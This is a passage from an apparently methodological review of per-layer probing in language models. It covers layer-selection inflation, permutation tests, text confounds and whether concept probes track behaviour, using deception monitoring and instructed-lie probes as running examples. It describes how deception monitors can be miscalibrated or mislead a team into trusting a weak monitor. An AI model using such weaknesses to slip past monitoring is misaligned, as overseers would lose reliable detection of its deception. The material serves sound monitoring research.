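Curves can also suggest where in the model something happens. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) probed all 48 blocks of Boltz-1, a model that predicts the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it, to identify which parts of the protein line the pocket where a molecule binds. The probes did worst on unfamiliar pockets in familiar families of protein, and this gap already existed after the first block. Its cause must therefore lie in the input or the first block, and reading a later layer would not remove it. A single layer's score could not have supported either conclusion.

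### Neighbouring layers are not replications

In Mehta and Datta's Llama results, all seven layers from 32 to 80 have a p-value below 0.002. It is tempting to count them as seven confirmations, but they come from the same 94 questions, the same step counts and activations that share most of their content. If the errors at $k$ layers all correlate at $c$, averaging the layers is worth only

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

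independent measurements. At $c = 0.9$, seven layers are worth 1.09 and 32 layers are worth 1.11. Better evidence comes from new runs and new questions. Mehta and Datta found the negative correlation again in the other two models. They also found it when Llama answered 50 questions from another benchmark, StrategyQA, where it was stronger than −0.72 at every layer from 8 to 80.

Researchers often want to report the layer where a signal first appears. One noisy point above a threshold is weak evidence, so a natural rule is to wait for three layers in a row. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues show how this rule can fail. They simulated activations at 65 stages and added a signal from stage 20 onwards, so any earlier onset had to be false. The noise at each stage partly carried over from the stage before,

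$$\varepsilon_\ell = a\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\eta_\ell,$$

where $\eta_\ell$ is fresh noise and $a$ is the correlation between neighbouring stages.

The true onset was stage 20. With a weak signal, the three-stage rule put it at stage 22 when $a=0$ and at stage 1 when $a=0.9$. In the second case, the curve lay close to the threshold, and the shared noise lifted three neighbouring points above it together. Requiring five stages in a row gave the correct answer. With a strong signal, both rules were exact.

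This failure occurred in one simulated scenario, so the results on the real model are more persuasive. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues shuffled the pocket labels within each protein 100 times, refitted the probes at every block, and counted how often each rule found an onset in the resulting meaningless curves. The rule requiring only one block above the threshold found an onset in about 70% of them, the three-block rule in 12% to 17%, and the five-block rule in 4% to 7%, against a target of 5%. Each repetition used the same shuffled labels at all 48 blocks. Separate shuffles would have removed the resemblance between neighbouring blocks and made long runs look rarer than they are.

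A study of a 32-layer language model would need to calibrate its own rule, because five layers is not a universal standard. The five-stage rule correctly placed the onset at stage 20 in one simulation, but that is weak evidence that the rule is reliable. When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues resampled the simulated proteins, the interval for that onset ran from stage 0 to stage 22.

Comparing onsets is also risky because a weaker signal crosses a fixed threshold later even if it begins at the same layer. Deception may therefore appear to "emerge later" in one model than in another only because the probe works less well in the first. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had planned to compare onsets between familiar and unfamiliar proteins, but every group was above the threshold from the first block. They reported their main measure as uninformative and used a second one that they had declared in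 advance, the layer by which 90% of the improvement over the first layer has occurred. That measure depends on the observed maximum, so noise in the peak affects it too.

### The peak may be in the wrong place

Llama's strongest correlation, leaving aside the embeddings, is at layer 8 of 80 (10% of the way through the model), Qwen's is at layer 64 of 80 (80%), and Phi-3's is at layer 16 of 40 (40%). The Llama peak, at least, is too uncertain to support a theory about these differences. With 94 questions, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.09. If the errors at two layers correlate at 0.9, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.04. Llama's correlation is 0.05 higher at layer 8 than at layer 40, and its correlations from layer 32 to layer 80 span less than 0.04. Mehta and Datta call all the peak locations exploratory. They also measured only every eighth layer,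 so the strongest layer may be one they skipped.

The Llama analysis covers five steps as well as 11 layers, and the negative correlation is strongest at step 4. But short runs end before the later steps, so the number of usable questions falls from 99 at step 1 to 65 at step 5. Part of any change between steps may therefore come from the change in questions.

Significance marks can make a peak look sharper than it is. For 55 combinations of step and layer, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 0.0009. At step 4, layers 32 and 40 meet this threshold (p = 0.0007 and 0.0003), but the five later layers do not (p = 0.0011 to 0.0019). A plot that marked only layers 32 and 40 would suggest a localised effect, although all seven correlations are nearly the same.

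The highest point on a curve isn't necessarily the most reliable either. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which studies how a language model represents demographic identity, measures the effect of an intervention at each of 32 layers. In three cases, the layer with the largest effect failed a test that corrected for the search across layers, while a layer with a smaller, steadier effect passed. For race and religion, effects of 0.0030 at layer 7 and 0.0026 at layer 10 failed, and an effect of 0.0010 at layer 1 passed. A plot of effect sizes without intervals would have drawn attention to the wrong layers.

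An analyst can also mark layers on the curve using a causal test. In activation patching, for example, the analyst copies one layer's activation from a run where the model has an incentive to deceive into a run where it has none, and measures how much the model's output changes. If the analyst ranks the layers this way on the 60 scenarios and then reports the correlation with behaviour at the highest-ranked layers, both results depend on the same scenarios, even though the ranking doesn't use the correlation. A few scenarios with unusually strong reactions could put a layer near the top and also produce its high correlation.

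To check for this, the analyst can rank the layers on half the scenarios, compute the correlation on the other half, swap the halves, and repeat over many random splits. A clear drop from the original correlation suggests that reusing the scenarios inflated it. Some of the drop may occur because a ranking from 30 scenarios is noisier than one from 60 and will pick worse layers more often.

### When the signal comes from the text

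At layer 0, Mehta and Datta's correlation is strongly positive in Llama and Qwen, the opposite of what they found at every later layer. The layer 0 activation is the embedding of a single token, before any layer has processed it, so it contains nothing about the question or the documents. They suggest that runs may often have ended the step with the same token, and plot layer 0 separately for this reason.

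Ignoring layer 0 isn't enough, because later layers add to the residual stream and the word's identity stays in it. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports probes on pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". With a full stop at the end, the last token is the same in both sentences, so AUROC at layer 0 is exactly 0.5. Without it, the last token is the word that makes the sentence true or false, and AUROC at layer 0 averaged 0.534 over six models. That difference is small, but a later result differed more between the two designs. A full linear probe beat a single truth direction by an average of 0.094 with the full stop, but only 0.016 without it. An analyst who left out the full stop would have concluded that truth lies along one direction, when the direction mostly encoded which word came last.

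A chance result at layer 0 doesn't rule out such effects. If every prompt ends with the same token, the score at layer 0 is uninformative by design, and attention can bring in words from the rest of the prompt from layer 1 onwards. *Readable, Faithful, Used* could not compare layer 1 with the embeddings to find out what layer 1 encodes, because its prompts share their final token.

Probing a model that lacks the behaviour gives another check. The small model in *From Behavior to Mechanism* had never produced the responses in question, yet a probe on it scored well above chance. Much of what the large model's probe detected must therefore be available from the prompts, and a per-layer curve for the small model could look convincing even though that model lacks the behaviour. Adding or removing the direction in the large model gives better evidence that it matters there. Adding it to the activations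 raised the rate of the behaviour from 0% to 86%, and removing it cut the natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

The check that takes the least compute is to train a classifier on the words of the prompt, without activations, and draw its score as a horizontal line across the curve. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, cites an example from research on detecting which texts were in a model's training data. Das and colleagues found that a classifier with no access to the model did well on several standard benchmarks for this task, because the texts inside and outside the training data came from different periods and so differed in topic and style.

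Agents that read the same documents will tend to have similar activations and behave similarly, so Mehta and Datta also compared the activations with the text. Overlap in the words the agents had read, weighted towards rare words, had a correlation of −0.63 with the variation in step counts, against −0.35 for the activations at layer 40. After they controlled for overlap in the full text, the correlation for the activations was 0.09 and no longer significant. The overall curve also averages easy and hard questions, which gave different results when they were split. On the 50 easy questions, the correlation was between about −0.5 and −0.57 at every layer after the embeddings, while on the 44 hard ones it was close to zero throughout.

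### The max-statistic permutation test

The max-statistic permutation test allows for the layer search by repeating it on shuffled labels. Vicidomini applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 45 pairs of true and false sentences about well-known facts and 29 layers, counting the embeddings. The steps are:

1. Compute the cross-validated AUROC at every layer and record the highest value, $A_{\text{obs}}$. This was 0.938, at layer 16.
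2. Randomly swap the labels "true" and "false" within pairs, and use the same swapped labels at every layer.
3. Rerun the entire pipeline on these labels, including the search over layers, and record the highest AUROC, $A_b$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Vicidomini used $B = 200$ shuffles.
5. Calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : A_b \ge A_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The highest AUROC from each shuffle of the labels averaged 0.588, and 95% of these values were below 0.664. None of the 200 shuffles reached the 0.938 obtained with the real labels, so $p = (0+1)/(200+1) = 1/201$, about 0.005. Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero.

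Using the same shuffle at every layer keeps the layers as closely related as they are in the real data. *Readable, Faithful, Used* does the equivalent by flipping the sign of each case's effect at all 32 layers together. If the analyst shuffled each layer separately, the layers would act as if independent, the shuffled maxima would be too high, and the test would miss real effects. But for the run-length rules above, the same mistake would make false onsets look rarer than they are.

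In the running example, the analyst shuffles the 60 behaviour scores among the scenarios, recomputes all 32 correlations, and keeps the one furthest from zero. If the layers' errors correlate at 0.9, a correlation must reach about 0.33 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.40 under Bonferroni and 0.25 for a single layer fixed in advance. Layers 14, 19 and 24 pass the 0.33 threshold. Layer 12 fails at 0.31, but its gap of 0.03 from layer 14 is less than one standard error, so the data don't show that layer 14 is better.

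Vicidomini's 0.938 is the highest of 29 held-out scores, and a significant result does not correct the effect size for that selection. Subtracting 0.088, the amount by which the average shuffled maximum exceeds 0.5, would not correct it either, because that is the inflation when no layer predicts better than chance, and here some do. The p-value does not measure the effect size. Vicidomini obtained the same p-value of 0.005 on two harder sets of sentences, where the AUROC was 0.792 and 0.638, because 200 shuffles cannot give a smaller one.

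The shuffle test also doesn't rule out confounds, because shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the inputs, including any link through wording. A probe that responds only to wording will beat the shuffled results as easily as one that detects deception. Mehta and Datta got p-values below 0.002 from 10,000 shuffles at each layer, but the association disappeared once they controlled for the text.

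### Subtracting a control curve

If text differences raise the whole curve, one can estimate their contribution at each layer and subtract it. Braun tried this for benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. He trained probes at each layer to separate suspect questions from reference questions that the model had probably not seen. Because the two sets might also differ as text, he subtracted a placebo curve, meant to measure how well the probes would do from surface differences alone.

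Some correction was clearly necessary, because the placebo curves in six audits of real models were not flat. In a comparison of texts from different periods, the curve varied by up to 29.1 percentage points between layers. The curves were less flat when the two sets of questions differed more on the surface.

But the placebo curve is itself an estimate, and the permutation test Braun used to judge significance treated this correction as fixed. He re-estimated the curve with different random splits in four audits of models deliberately trained on test questions. Its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation results. If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is 1.6 to 1.9 times the one he had used. Including the extra variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun drew no conclusion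 about contamination.

The problem had not appeared in his simulations, where he matched questions on the exact feature that made them differ. On real text, he had only an approximation of that feature. When he made the matching worse in the simulations, the extra noise appeared there too.

The same problem arises when a study subtracts the curve of a smaller model or a text-only classifier from the original curve. The analyst should refit both curves on each resample of the data and compute the interval for their difference. The corrected curve may be less biased than the original but still too noisy to use.

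### Labelling a curve

A vertical line should mark the layer that the analyst fixed in advance, either by a behaviour-blind rule or using separate outcomes. The abstract should quote the result at that layer. Without the line, most readers will remember the peak value of 0.46.

The curve also needs a confidence band that covers all its layers at once. If an analyst draws a separate 95% interval at each of 32 layers, between one and two of them will miss the true value on average, and the interval at the peak is especially likely to miss. To build the band, the analyst resamples the 60 scenarios with replacement, recomputes every layer on each resample, and records the largest deviation from the original curve, in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these deviations sets the band's width.

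If the errors correlate at 0.9, the band extends about 2.5 standard errors either side of the curve, instead of the usual 1.96. Because it covers all the layers together, it remains valid for whichever one turns out highest. The band runs from about 0.16 to 0.68 at layer 19, and from 0.02 to 0.60 at layer 14, where the interval for a layer fixed in advance is narrower, at 0.09 to 0.55. Resampling should keep related scenarios together. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues found that resampling whole families of proteins, rather than single proteins, roughly doubled the width of their intervals.

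Everything away from the line is exploratory, and the caption should say so. Mehta and Datta call their original Llama result exploratory, which they found by scanning 55 combinations of step and layer. They fixed the expected direction of the correlation before the replications, but not the layer, so they also call the peak locations exploratory. Vicidomini marks which predictions he registered before the runs, including two that failed. In his tests of whether truth lies along one direction, he separates "controlled experiments", which count only if they beat the permutation results, from "visual observations", which attach a descriptive number to a picture. By that distinction, a per-layer curve with no test that accounts for the search over layers is a visual observation.

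For the running example, the caption would state that the analyst chose layer 14 using concept pairs before running any scenarios, that the band covers all 32 layers together, and that the peak at layer 19 is exploratory and needs testing on new scenarios.

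## How large the inflation is in practice

Measuring selection optimism requires two scores for the winning layer, one on the data used to select it and one on new data. Few probe studies report both. Some, including *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* and *Character Information in Language Models*, compare the highest test score of any layer with the test score of a layer chosen on other data. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) reran their evaluation with nested cross-validation in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, and Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar check in *The Confidence Manifold*.

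| Study | Models and tasks | Data | Candidates | Measure | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* | 6 models of brain recordings, trained and untrained, on 3 datasets | 159 to 2,600 test windows | Internal stages, 12 in one model | AUROC or accuracy | 0.034 on average, 0.191 at most |
| *Character Information in Language Models* | 16 language models, 11 spelling tasks | 800 examples per task | 12 layers | Accuracy | 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task |
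| Lee and colleagues | 3 language models, 3 hallucination datasets | 4,135 to 20,000 examples | 28 or 32 layers | AUROC | 0.010 at most |
| Cho and colleagues | 2 language models, 1 set of questions | 817 questions | 10 probe dimensions, one layer | AUROC | +0.005 and −0.026 |

The largest differences are from models that are not language models, and the last row turns out not to concern layers at all.

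### Large differences in models of brain recordings

The EEG study tests six neural networks that process electrical recordings from the scalp. Its numbers may not carry over to language models, but the problem of choosing a layer is the same. At each internal stage of a network, the researchers fitted a logistic-regression probe to tell, for example, people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. They did this for each trained network and an untrained copy with random weights, on three datasets, for a total of 36 combinations. For each combination, they chose a stage using validation data, then compared its test score with the highest test score of any stage.

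The average difference was 0.034. In 10 of the 36 combinations it was zero, because no stage did better on the test data than the one chosen using the validation data. In another combination it was 0.191.

This difference is not pure selection optimism. Let $k$ be the stage with the highest test score and $v$ the stage chosen on validation data. The error at $v$ averages zero, so the expected difference is

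$$E[\hat r_k - \hat r_v] = E[\varepsilon_k] + E[\rho_k - \rho_v].$$

The first term is the optimism, and the second is the true gap between the two stages, which is positive when the stage chosen using the validation data is the worse one. Small datasets tend to increase both terms. The averages below are calculated from the study's 36 published differences.

| Task | Test windows | Measure | Average difference |
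|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 159 | AUROC | 0.075 |
| Which of four movements someone imagines | 1,152 | Accuracy | 0.016 |
| Which of two movements someone imagines | 2,600 | AUROC | 0.011 |

The Alzheimer's data account for about three quarters of the total. If the 159 windows were independent and the 12 stages were equally good with independent errors, the normal formula would predict an excess of about 0.04 at an AUROC near 0.9. The observed excess is 0.075, nearly twice that. One likely reason is that the windows come from only four people. Windows from the same person resemble each other, so the effective sample is much smaller than 159. Poor choices on the validation data may explain some of the rest. The three datasets differ in task and measure, so the table does not isolate the effect of sample size.

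Choosing the stage on test data also changed conclusions. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate stage seemed to beat the network's output when the researchers chose it on test data, but fell more than 0.01 below the output when they chose it on validation data. For one network on the Alzheimer's data, an advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. The intermediate stage kept a real advantage in 11 combinations. The largest was 0.202, but an untrained copy of the same network had an advantage of 0.183, so most of the effect came from the network's design rather than its training.

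Choosing the stage on validation data gave unstable results. On the Alzheimer's data, the benefit of training one network was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because several stages had nearly the same validation score and the choice among them differed between runs.

### Small differences in language models

*Character Information in Language Models* fitted probes for simple properties of a word, such as its last letter or length, in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers used three-fold cross-validation, kept all examples of a word in the same fold, and chose the layer for each test fold using the other two. Taking the highest score over layers instead raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

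These values are about what the normal formula predicts. An accuracy of 0.6 on 800 examples has a standard error of 0.017. With 12 equally good layers, the expected excess is 0.028 if their errors are independent and 0.009 if the errors correlate at 0.9. The smallest observed values suggest that on some tasks one layer was clearly better than the rest. The study also found that the excess did not increase with model depth, but this is little evidence about the effect of having more candidates, since every model was probed at 12 layers regardless of depth.

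Lee and colleagues trained probes to separate factual from hallucinated answers in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their nested estimates differed from the ordinary cross-validated ones by at most 0.010 in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They reran their full pipeline, which may have used their method of averaging the five best layers rather than choosing one, so the result may not apply exactly to a single best layer. A similarly small difference is plausible for a single layer, though. On their smallest dataset, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.004 if the examples are independent, and choosing among 32 equally good layers with errors correlated at 0.9 would add less than 0.003 to the estimate.

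The layers in Lee and colleagues' study also differed in quality. The best layer averaged 0.952, the middle layer 0.941, and a layer picked at random 0.918. Most of the gap between the best layer and a random one must be real, because selection could not produce a gap that large with so much data. The choice of layer can therefore matter even when selection optimism is low.

The figures from Cho and colleagues do not measure layer selection, so they are not further evidence of a small effect. Cho and colleagues first reduce each activation to a few directions related to whether an answer is correct, then classify it in that smaller space. Their main text says the inner loop of the nested check chooses both the layer and the number of directions, but the detailed protocol lists only ten possible numbers of directions, from 1 to 16, and no layers.

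The comparison was between the nested procedure and a fixed choice of eight directions. For Qwen2-7B, the fixed choice scored 0.910 and the nested procedure 0.905. For GPT-2 Large, the scores were 0.761 and 0.788, which gives the negative value. The difference of −0.026 means that choosing the number of directions within each fold worked better for that model than always using eight. It cannot be selection optimism, because selection cannot lower the highest score in a search. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviation across folds, which was 0.04 to 0.05.

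Cho and colleagues chose the best layer for each of their 11 models, at depths from 46% to 100%, and reported AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 at those layers. The nested check does not show how much this choice raised the AUROCs. Based on the formula, the increase was probably small with 817 questions, but they did not measure it.

### New random seeds are not new data

Some studies repeat the fit with different random seeds and report the average score at the best layer. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) does this for a probe that predicts a model's loss on each next token. The score is the rank correlation between the probe's output and that loss, controlling for the model's confidence and the size of the activation.

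Carmichael first ran the probe at every layer with one seed and shortlisted up to five layers. The chosen layer was the one with the highest average over seven new seeds, and that same average is the reported result. Changing the seed changes the probe's random starting weights, but not the text or the model's activations. If the validation text happens to raise layer 8's score, it will do so under all seven seeds.

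Changing the seed made very little difference. On GPT-2, 20 seeds at layer 11 gave an average of 0.282 with a standard deviation of 0.001. An interval based on that deviation shows how reproducible the fit is on this text, but it shows almost nothing about how the layer would do on other text.

Carmichael's results on Qwen 2.5 0.5B show that different seeds can give similar scores that are all wrong. With fewer than 450 training tokens per number in the activation, the scores were close to each other and near the level of a worthless probe. With more than 600, they rose to the level Carmichael reports for the model.

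Carmichael also argues that the flat curve over the top three layers limits how optimistic the reported score can be. Choosing the highest of a fixed set of layers can add little if they all score within 0.01 of each other. But these three were selected because they scored highest, and a favourable sample can raise the scores of three neighbouring layers together. The paper also includes a separate test split, which is a better check because it uses different text.

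### A reproducible direction and a reproducible layer

A split-half check can also test less than it seems to. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studied how the difference-of-means direction for a concept changes from layer to layer, using 17 concepts and 29 base models. To see how much of the change was noise, Henry split each concept's roughly 250 pairs in half, computed the direction separately on each half, and measured the cosine similarity between the two at the same layer. The average was 0.970 in seven models and 0.760 in an eighth, Gemma-2-2B.

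This shows that the direction at a given layer is reproducible in most of the models. The check holds the layer fixed, so it does not show that both halves would lead to the same choice of layer. Henry's chosen layers were considerably deeper than in the pilot data. Henry attributes some of this to steadier estimates from more pairs, but the method also forces one chosen layer in each model to be at the end.

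Henry's rule finds the layers where the concept separates best, marks a region around each of these peaks, and picks the layer just after each region. Henry tested layers by removing the concept's direction at each one and measuring how much of the separation remained at the end of the model. Removal worked better at the chosen layers than at the peaks in 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model (69.2%).

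However, the chosen layers are never earlier than the peaks, and removing a concept later leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild it. Henry therefore added a control that compared the chosen layers with others at similar depths. The chosen layers did better in only 263 of the 493 comparisons (53.3%), which is no better than chance (p = 0.456), so the advantage had come from depth rather than from the rule.

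Henry also tried eight combinations of which models to include and how to summarise the results. Only the paper's own combination was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.037), and Henry declined to count it as an effect. An author who had run only that combination could have reported a successful layer-selection rule.

These results are a reason not to credit a selection rule for an improvement that any layer of similar depth would have given. That mistake is different from selection optimism, which none of these results estimates. In the running example, if layer 19 beats layer 14 on new scenarios, the analyst should also check layers 18 and 20 before concluding that layer 19 is special.

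### When the inflation works against the claim

Inflation does not always favour the researcher's conclusion. Suppose a study claims that method A is better than method B, and selection inflates their scores by $b_A$ and $b_B$ on average. The measured difference is then too large by

$$b_A - b_B.$$

If the researcher chooses B's layer on the test data and A's layer on other data, $b_A$ is zero and the comparison understates A's advantage. A reader can then accept a result in A's favour without knowing the size of the bias.

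In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues average five layers chosen within the training data and score 0.954. The single layer that scored highest in the evaluation gets 0.952. Any inflation in the 0.952 from choosing the layer this way makes their own method look worse by comparison.

They also use the 0.952 to argue that a simple probe beats more complicated ones. The bias can favour the simple probe in this comparison, because some of the complicated probes combine information from many layers and so had no best layer to pick. The highest-scoring alternative reached 0.890. The conclusion is safe only because the gap of 0.062 is six times the largest difference in the nested check.

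Cho and colleagues gave a rival method a similar advantage by choosing the direction of its score that produced the higher AUROC on the full dataset. Their own method still beat it by 0.343 on average, which they rightly describe as a lower limit.

This inflation strengthens claims that a signal is absent. Carmichael reports scores of about 0.09 for two Llama models, against 0.313 for Mistral 7B, and concludes that the Llama models have lost the signal. Choosing the best layer can only have made the Llama scores too high on average. An analyst who searches all 32 layers and finds no correlation above 0.10 has stronger evidence of a weak probe than one who tried a single layer.

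Choosing on the test data for both sides of a comparison need not cancel the biases. In the EEG study, it added 0.047 on average for the trained networks and 0.021 for their untrained copies, so a study that chose both this way would have overstated the benefit of training by 0.026. This difference could not be worked out from the number of stages, because each trained network has the same number as its copy.

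A conservative bias is also conservative only on average, and in any one sample the chosen layer may have been an unlucky choice. Showing that the bias is conservative supports the direction of a claimed effect but leaves its size uncertain.

### Why the results differ, and what 60 scenarios might do

Sample size explains much of the spread. Lee and colleagues, with thousands of examples, found differences of at most 0.010, while differences reached 0.019 on the spelling tasks, which had 800 examples each. Within the EEG study, the average fell from 0.075 on the smallest dataset to 0.011 on the largest, though single combinations reached about 0.04 on each of the two larger datasets. The relevant sample size is the number of unrelated cases, which may be far below 60 if the scenarios are related.

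The number of layers matters less. Going from 12 equally good layers to 32 raises the expected excess by only 27%, and Lee and colleagues searched the most layers but found one of the smallest differences. Searching over other choices, such as the readout, may matter more. In the evaluation-awareness study, choosing the best of the untrained oracle's 18 readouts raised the AUROC by about 0.22, more than any difference in the EEG study, though some of that may reflect real differences between the readouts.

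The shape of the curve matters only when there is enough noise for a worse layer to score highest. Lee and colleagues' curve is fairly flat near the top, with five neighbouring layers all scoring above 0.93 for Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset. But with over 4,000 examples, choosing among them made little difference to the reported score.

None of the four studies in the first table resembles a test of what a model does in 60 scenarios. The spelling probes predict facts about words. Lee and colleagues applied their probes to answers supplied by the dataset, not written by the model. In a small pilot on 817 answers written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their direction from the supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly below chance. That pilot tested transfer to behaviour but did not measure how much a search over layers would have added. The Alzheimer's data are closest in sample size, but they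 come from people and a different kind of network.

Di Cicco's probe for code correctness is a closer comparison because it predicts what the model itself does. But Di Cicco trained it on outcomes, had over seven times as many tasks as the running example has scenarios, and found almost no difference between layers.

The excess on the spelling tasks can be roughly extrapolated to 60 examples and 32 layers. If all layers are equally good, cutting the examples from 800 to 60 multiplies the excess by about 3.7, and raising the number of layers from 12 to 32 multiplies it by a further 1.27. The range of 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy then becomes about 0.005 to 0.09. A correlation near zero has about twice the standard error of an accuracy near 0.5, so the excess in a correlation could be about 0.01 to 0.18. The low end is probably too low, because when layers truly differ, the excess grows faster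 than this as the sample shrinks. The range includes the 0.09 that the normal formula gives for 32 worthless layers with errors correlated at 0.9, but it is too wide for an analyst to work out how far to discount a correlation of 0.46.

A direct measurement would need many more scenarios than a typical behaviour test. Suppose a researcher records how often a model deceives in each of 1,000 unrelated scenarios, and scores every scenario with concept-trained probes at all 32 layers. The researcher then:

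1. draws 60 scenarios at random and finds the layer with the highest correlation;
2. computes that layer's correlation on the other 940 scenarios;
3. subtracts the second correlation from the first;
4. repeats this a thousand times and averages the differences.

The average estimates the selection optimism for 60 scenarios, without the second term that complicates the EEG results. Computing the blind layer's correlation on the same 940 scenarios would also show which selection rule gives the better probe. Drawing 20, 120 or 240 scenarios instead of 60 would show how quickly the inflation falls as the sample grows.

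Running the model takes the most compute. At 20 runs per scenario, 1,000 scenarios take 20,000 runs, and the researcher would have to repeat the work for several models and behaviours because the correlation between layers may differ across them. A researcher who already has several hundred outcomes and saved activations from every layer could do a smaller version without running the model again.

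## Whether the best layer for a concept is the right layer for behaviour

Choosing layer 14 on the concept pairs avoids selection optimism. The main objection to choosing a layer without behaviour outcomes is that the layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the one whose signal tracks what the model does. An analyst who looks only at the easiest layer to read can miss a real relation between the concept and the behaviour.

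Suppose the true correlation with deception is 0.15 at layer 14 and 0.46 at layer 19. With 60 scenarios, a test would find a significant correlation about 21% of the time at layer 14 and about 96% of the time at layer 19. A blind analyst who chose layer 14 would therefore miss the effect in roughly four studies out of five, and might discard a probe that works at layer 19. Choosing the layer by behaviour outcomes carries a different risk, because selection can inflate the measured correlation and lead a team to trust a weak monitor.

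A layer is right for predicting behaviour if the probe's scores there track what the model goes on to do, and right for intervention if changing the activations there changes what the model does. A layer can be right for prediction but not for intervention, because a by-product of a decision can predict behaviour without influencing it. A behaviour probe only has to predict, but much of the evidence comes from intervention experiments.

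### Concepts that do not track behaviour

One study found a large gap between concept and behaviour in how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles questions that have no answer. The researchers saved its activations at the last prompt token for 3,369 questions, 1,031 of them unanswerable, and fitted a logistic probe at every layer. By layer 15, the probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. But the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, and probes trained to detect correct abstention reached at most 74.1% at any layer.

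An analyst without behaviour outcomes would probably choose layer 15, where the score hardly predicts abstention. Negative scores mean unanswerable, and the unanswerable questions that the model answered averaged −1.82, while those it declined averaged −1.47. If the scores are roughly normal, the published spreads imply an AUROC of about 0.41 for predicting abstention among these questions, slightly worse than chance (0.5).

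Another layer would probably not have helped here, so this is a weaker case for choosing the layer on outcomes than it looks. The model declined 27% of the answerable questions and a slightly smaller share of the unanswerable ones. Abstention is therefore almost unrelated to answerability, and even a perfect answerability probe would predict it badly. The behaviour labels may be part of the problem, since they come from a small judge model and the researchers checked only 15 of them by hand.

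*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found a similar gap with instructed lies. Kumar told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions falsely, but 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive responses still contained the right answer, so they may not have been lies. In the two models where Kumar checked, the probe separated both the successful and the failed lies from honest answers with an AUROC of at least 0.998, so it was apparently detecting the instruction to lie, whether or not the model followed it. Comparing layers by concept accuracy could not have revealed this, because the accuracy was already nearly perfect.

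### Forming a concept and acting on it

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* picks the layer where a concept seems to form and also tests what the model uses that concept for. It breaks the computation into sparse features, which are small components that a separately trained network uses to approximate the MLPs' output. Some features contribute only to the probe's score, some only to the next token, and some to both.

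In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity score cut that score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8. For example, a model given a harassment report that quotes an insult may detect the insult and still predict a harmless next word such as "removed".

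The separation was much weaker for truthfulness, the tested concept closest to honesty. Removing the features specific to the probe changed the next token in 25% of cases. Removing the shared features cut the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed the token in 67% of cases, so in this model most of the truthfulness signal depended on features that also affected the output. That is encouraging for honesty probes, although a different token doesn't necessarily mean a different decision about whether to deceive. The experiment also measured the effect of removing features, not how well the scores predict behaviour. A toxicity score with no effect on the next token could still predict behaviour if both depend on the same feature of the prompt.

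A model's decision can't always be changed at the layer where it is located. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied maths solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation to score possible next tokens. For each error, they recorded the layer where the written sign had its largest lead over the other sign. Across five models and two kinds of problem, this layer was in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of the errors.

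Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted a "sign direction" from the activations. They had chosen the layers, the direction and the pass marks on 1,000 cases and fixed them before scoring 2,253 others. On the held-out errors, the subtraction flipped between 4% and 93% of signs, depending on the model and the kind of problem. It flipped 13 out of 14 signs for Llama-3.3-70B on integration by parts, but almost nothing flipped in Phi-4, although 97% of Phi-4's errors on determinants had peaked late. About 15 of Phi-4's layers push towards the same sign by a wide margin.

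This is weaker evidence against blind layer selection than the paper's title suggests. Agarwal and colleagues compared models at similar depths, so their results do not show that another layer of Phi-4 would have worked better. They also used the sign the model wrote, not concept labels, to locate the decision. Correct signs generally peaked as late as wrong ones, so knowing where the model settles on a sign does not help predict an error.

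### When a blind measure finds the right layer

Steering also provides the best evidence that an analyst can find a good layer without measuring behaviour at each one. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". At each layer, Billa measured how often the logit lens ranked the correct answer first and how much adding a difference-of-means direction for one answer raised that answer's probability. Across layers, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.92, depending on the model and the kind of prompt.

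Depth explains part of this agreement, because both measures rise towards the end of the network. In Gemma-2-2B, the pooled correlation was still 0.51 after controlling for layer number.

Billa also compared methods for choosing a layer in that model. The table shows how much the target answer's probability rose at the layer each method chose, for the three kinds of prompt with complete figures.

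| Prompts | Best layer, found by trying all 26 | Highest logit-lens accuracy | Highest trained-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences, such as days of the week | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.034 |

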